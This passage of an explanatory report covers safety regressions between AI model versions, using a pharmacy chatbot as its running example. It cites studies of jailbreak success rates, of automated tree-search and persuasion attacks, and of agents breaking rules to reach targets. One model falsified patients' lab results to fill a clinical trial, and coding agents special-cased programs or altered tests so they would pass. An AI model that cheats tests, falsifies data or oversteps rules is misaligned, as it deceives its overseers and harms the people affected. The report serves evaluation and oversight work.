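To detect a regression, the team runs its regression set on both versions, with the same settings and number of tries, and compares the results case by case. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions produce a different outcome.

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the customer to a person. If the pharmacy asks each version the same 400 questions once, and the outcome differs for 34 of them, D is 8.5%.

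Some of those changes would have happened even without a new version, so the team asks the old version all 400 questions again. Its two runs differ on 28 outcomes, or 7%, so most of the 8.5% difference between versions could be noise.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose that in 22 of the 34 cases the new version gives dosing advice where the old one referred the customer to a pharmacist, and the reverse happens in the other 12. If the two versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. That is reason to ask more questions, but not yet good evidence of a regression.

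D also misses some serious failures. If both versions answer a question but only the new one gets the dose wrong, the type of outcome hasn't changed. The pharmacist still has to score the answers.

A team needs a much larger test to detect a change in how often a rare failure occurs. If the true failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the team would need about 2,300 independent answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

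Testing a new version on a set of old failures can also make it look safer than it is. The team chose those cases because an earlier version failed on them, and the new version may fail on others. *RADE* therefore recommends using a fresh set of requests alongside the permanent set. For jailbreaks, testers also need to search for new attacks on each version, using the same tools, skill and number of tries each time.

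Mitra's study of Google's Gemma models shows that replaying old attacks can make a newer model look safer than it is. Attacks that software had evolved against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model. When Mitra replayed attacks from other generations on Gemma 3, between 4.5% and 6.7% succeeded, but a new search against Gemma 3 produced attacks that succeeded 33.7% of the time.

### Uneven progress between versions

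Mitra ran the search three times on each of four generations of Gemma, starting from the same 400 harmful requests, and also tried those requests unaltered.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Evolved attacks, all harms | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Evolved attacks, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
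| Evolved attacks, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

All three searches against Gemma 3 did better than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With so few runs, this could be chance, but the unaltered requests show the same pattern. Gemma 4 is the safest generation overall, but it is much worse on misinformation than the first two generations. The figures for individual harms are less certain, partly because a larger judging model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that Mitra's judge had labelled harmful.

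The cause of the setback is unknown. Gemma 3 was the first of the four to accept images, and Mitra suspects the redesign disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 accepts images too, so such a redesign doesn't have to make a model less safe.

Results for agents are also mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they would qualify.

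The researchers phrased each scenario in two ways, one that demanded the target and one that encouraged it. They tested nine pairs of older and newer models from the same product lines, and a panel of four models judged the results.

| Product line | Violations, older model | Violations, newer model | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
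| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
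| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Five product lines improved and four got worse, but only Grok and GPT, which both got worse, changed by clearly more than chance would explain. The violations by GLM, MiniMax and Gemini did become less severe. The intervals account for the choice of scenarios but not for variation between repeated runs, because Li and colleagues ran each version of a scenario only once per model.

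In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco tested all three with two kinds of automated attack, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. In a tree search, an attacker model tries several versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. In a persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, without seeing the reply. An attack succeeded if at least four of five judging models rated the answer harmful.

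| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, child safety only | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5.1 was about three times as easy to break as Fable 5 overall, but it was much better at resisting tree searches on child safety. However, the success rate of persuasion attacks on child safety rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, so the combined rate for both attacks hardly changed.

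Part of the overall increase came from Fable 5.1 replying more often. Among attempts that received a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a fairly small difference. For persuasion the rates were 0.7% and 9.5%, so Fable 5.1 does seem less resistant to persuasion.

However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have exaggerated the decline. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If two are enough, Opus 4.8 does worst. Fable 5 does best under every rule.

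### Weaknesses that last

Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, tracked one failure, cheating on tests, through 44 versions of six model families. They gave each version 20 small programming tasks under three levels of pressure. Every task came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. For example, a program for recognising palindromes had to reject a well-known palindrome to pass the fifth test. The honest response was to leave that test failing and report the problem, but an agent could cheat by adding a special case to the program or altering the test.

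Agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 attempts. The failure persisted most clearly in Moonshot AI's Kimi family. All six Kimi versions cheated between 78% and 95% of the time. In other families, the failure nearly disappeared from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in one of 60. The next three Claude versions never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 97% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 57% and GPT-6.1 Sol not at all.

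Some rates also rose suddenly. DeepSeek's went from 32% to 95% between V3 and R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Some neighbouring versions also differ in size or purpose, so not every change is a regression in the ordinary sense.

Overall, the average cheating rate stayed between 73% and 77% for versions released before July 2026, then dropped to 45%. Ozer and colleagues chose July as the dividing point after seeing the data, so the pattern needs checking against later releases. They also could not tell whether the rate dropped because developers had fixed the tendency or because newer models had recognised the test. The Claude results are the best sign here that an improvement can last, but those four versions came out within about three months.

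A model family's record predicted its next version's behavior poorly. Predictions that each version would cheat as often as its predecessor were off by an average of 18 percentage points, so the pharmacy can't rely on a supplier's good reputation in place of a test.

Security flaws in AI-written code have been more persistent. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven families, including three successive releases of each family's main model. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. The researchers checked whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack.

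In every model family, the newest main model wrote more programs that both worked and passed the security test than the oldest one did. But 13% to 28% of the newest models' programs worked and were insecure. This share can stay high even as models write more secure programs. From Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the share that worked but were insecure barely changed.

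Two old weaknesses remained in nearly every model. In log injection, an attacker inserts line breaks into a program's records to forge entries. In HTTP response splitting, line breaks let an attacker control part of what a web server sends back. Programmers have known how to prevent both for years, so these failures are predictable, but the developers' training has mostly not fixed them.

The newest models also brought back weaknesses that earlier ones had largely avoided. OpenAI's newest models made one type of memory error that its first models in the study never made. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated a flaw that can let an attacker run code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reintroduced it.

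In one case, greater sophistication seems to have caused the regression. Earlier models solved a search task by looking for plain text. Solutions from the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek let users enter complex search patterns, and an attacker can write a pattern that ties up the computer. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with its predecessor on every type of weakness, because a better overall result can hide such regressions.

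### A falling average with individual regressions

The strongest evidence of progress comes from a broader comparison by Nakao and Takemoto, who tested 72 models from January 2024 to April 2026 as controllers for a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of their responses.

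Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one. The trend held both among open models and among those available only through their developers. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports similar progress on a fixed set of prompts. Attack success fell in three of four model families, with the largest drop in Mistral's Pixtral, from 62.4% to 41.2%.

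These trends are compatible with frequent regressions. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of −0.61 means that the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer about 72% of the time, and the older one is safer the other 28%. The pairs mostly come from different companies, so these aren't the odds that a particular upgrade will be safer. Nakao and Takemoto did find a steady decline within the Claude and GPT families, but a weaker or less regular one in Gemini and Qwen.

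Within the Claude and Gemini families, models with fewer violations also tended to refuse harmless instructions more often. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of them, which would be a serious fault in a robot meant to bring patients water.

The same thing can happen inside one product. Suppose 40 of the pharmacy's 400 test questions are in Polish. The old version fails on 15 English questions and one Polish question, and the new version fails on two English questions and six Polish ones. Total failures have fallen from 16 to eight, but the failure rate in Polish has risen from 2.5% to 15%. An increase from one to six could be luck, so the team should write more Polish questions before deciding whether to switch.

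An average helps judge whether the industry is making progress, but it may be almost irrelevant to a customer who uses one version in one language for one purpose. The pharmacy should therefore set separate limits for its most serious failures, so that a drop in false refund promises cannot offset a rise in dangerous doses.

### Updates that nobody announces

A supplier sometimes changes a model, its filters or its instructions without changing the name, so customers may not know that anything has changed. A published safety test may then describe a system that customers no longer use.

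*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well outsiders can detect this. Its scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven that host models for others. It has 29 questions about version names, change records, safety tests and related matters.

| What the nine model companies provide | Companies |
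|---|---|
| Version names or dates | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one exact version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to check that the version in use is the one tested | 0 |

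Most of the companies publish a lot about safety. The main problem is that readers can't connect the results to the product. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, uses general model names. Developers who pay for access to the model can choose a dated version, but the report doesn't identify which one produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this by naming a fixed version, although some of its reported figures combine results from several internal versions.

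A model's general name can stay the same through many changes. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which exact version it was using. Some hosting companies also run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, which can affect its answers. Only one of the seven hosts disclosed the precision it used.

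Abraham and Bucknall looked only at what outsiders can see, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. The scorecard also doesn't measure how often unannounced changes make a product less safe. One person did the scoring, though a colleague checked the evidence.

Outsiders can repeat their own tests, but a change in the results doesn't show what caused it. The supplier may have altered the model or a filter, or the difference may be noise. Six of the nine companies also have terms of use that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it.

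To connect a safety test to the system in use, a version record would have to show:

- a permanent name for the exact model, which appears both in the safety report and with every answer
- the instructions, filters, tools and document sources in use during the test
- the numerical precision, and any rules that send some requests to a different model
- the date of each later change, and which tests the company repeated afterwards

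Outsiders would also need a way to check the record. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different code. An evaluator can note the code and later confirm that the version hasn't changed. This shows that fixed records are practical, but a code for the model alone would not reveal a change to a filter that runs separately.

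Companies may not want to publish their filters and instructions in full, because attackers could study them. Companies could still publish the date and general nature of each change. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to disclose every change to these components, update their documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and run a full new evaluation when abilities or refusals change substantially. The thresholds would be hard to set, and companies might tune their systems to the tests that trigger these duties.

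The pharmacy can test updates itself without waiting for better records. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies treat a supplier's update like any other software change and block it until it passes their own tests. The pharmacy can do this by renting a version that doesn't change, where the supplier offers one, and trying each new version on a copy of the chatbot before switching to it.

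If the pharmacy stays on a fixed version, it misses the supplier's safety improvements, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. The supplier may also change a separate filter while the version stays the same, so the pharmacy should run its regression set every week even when nothing appears to have changed.
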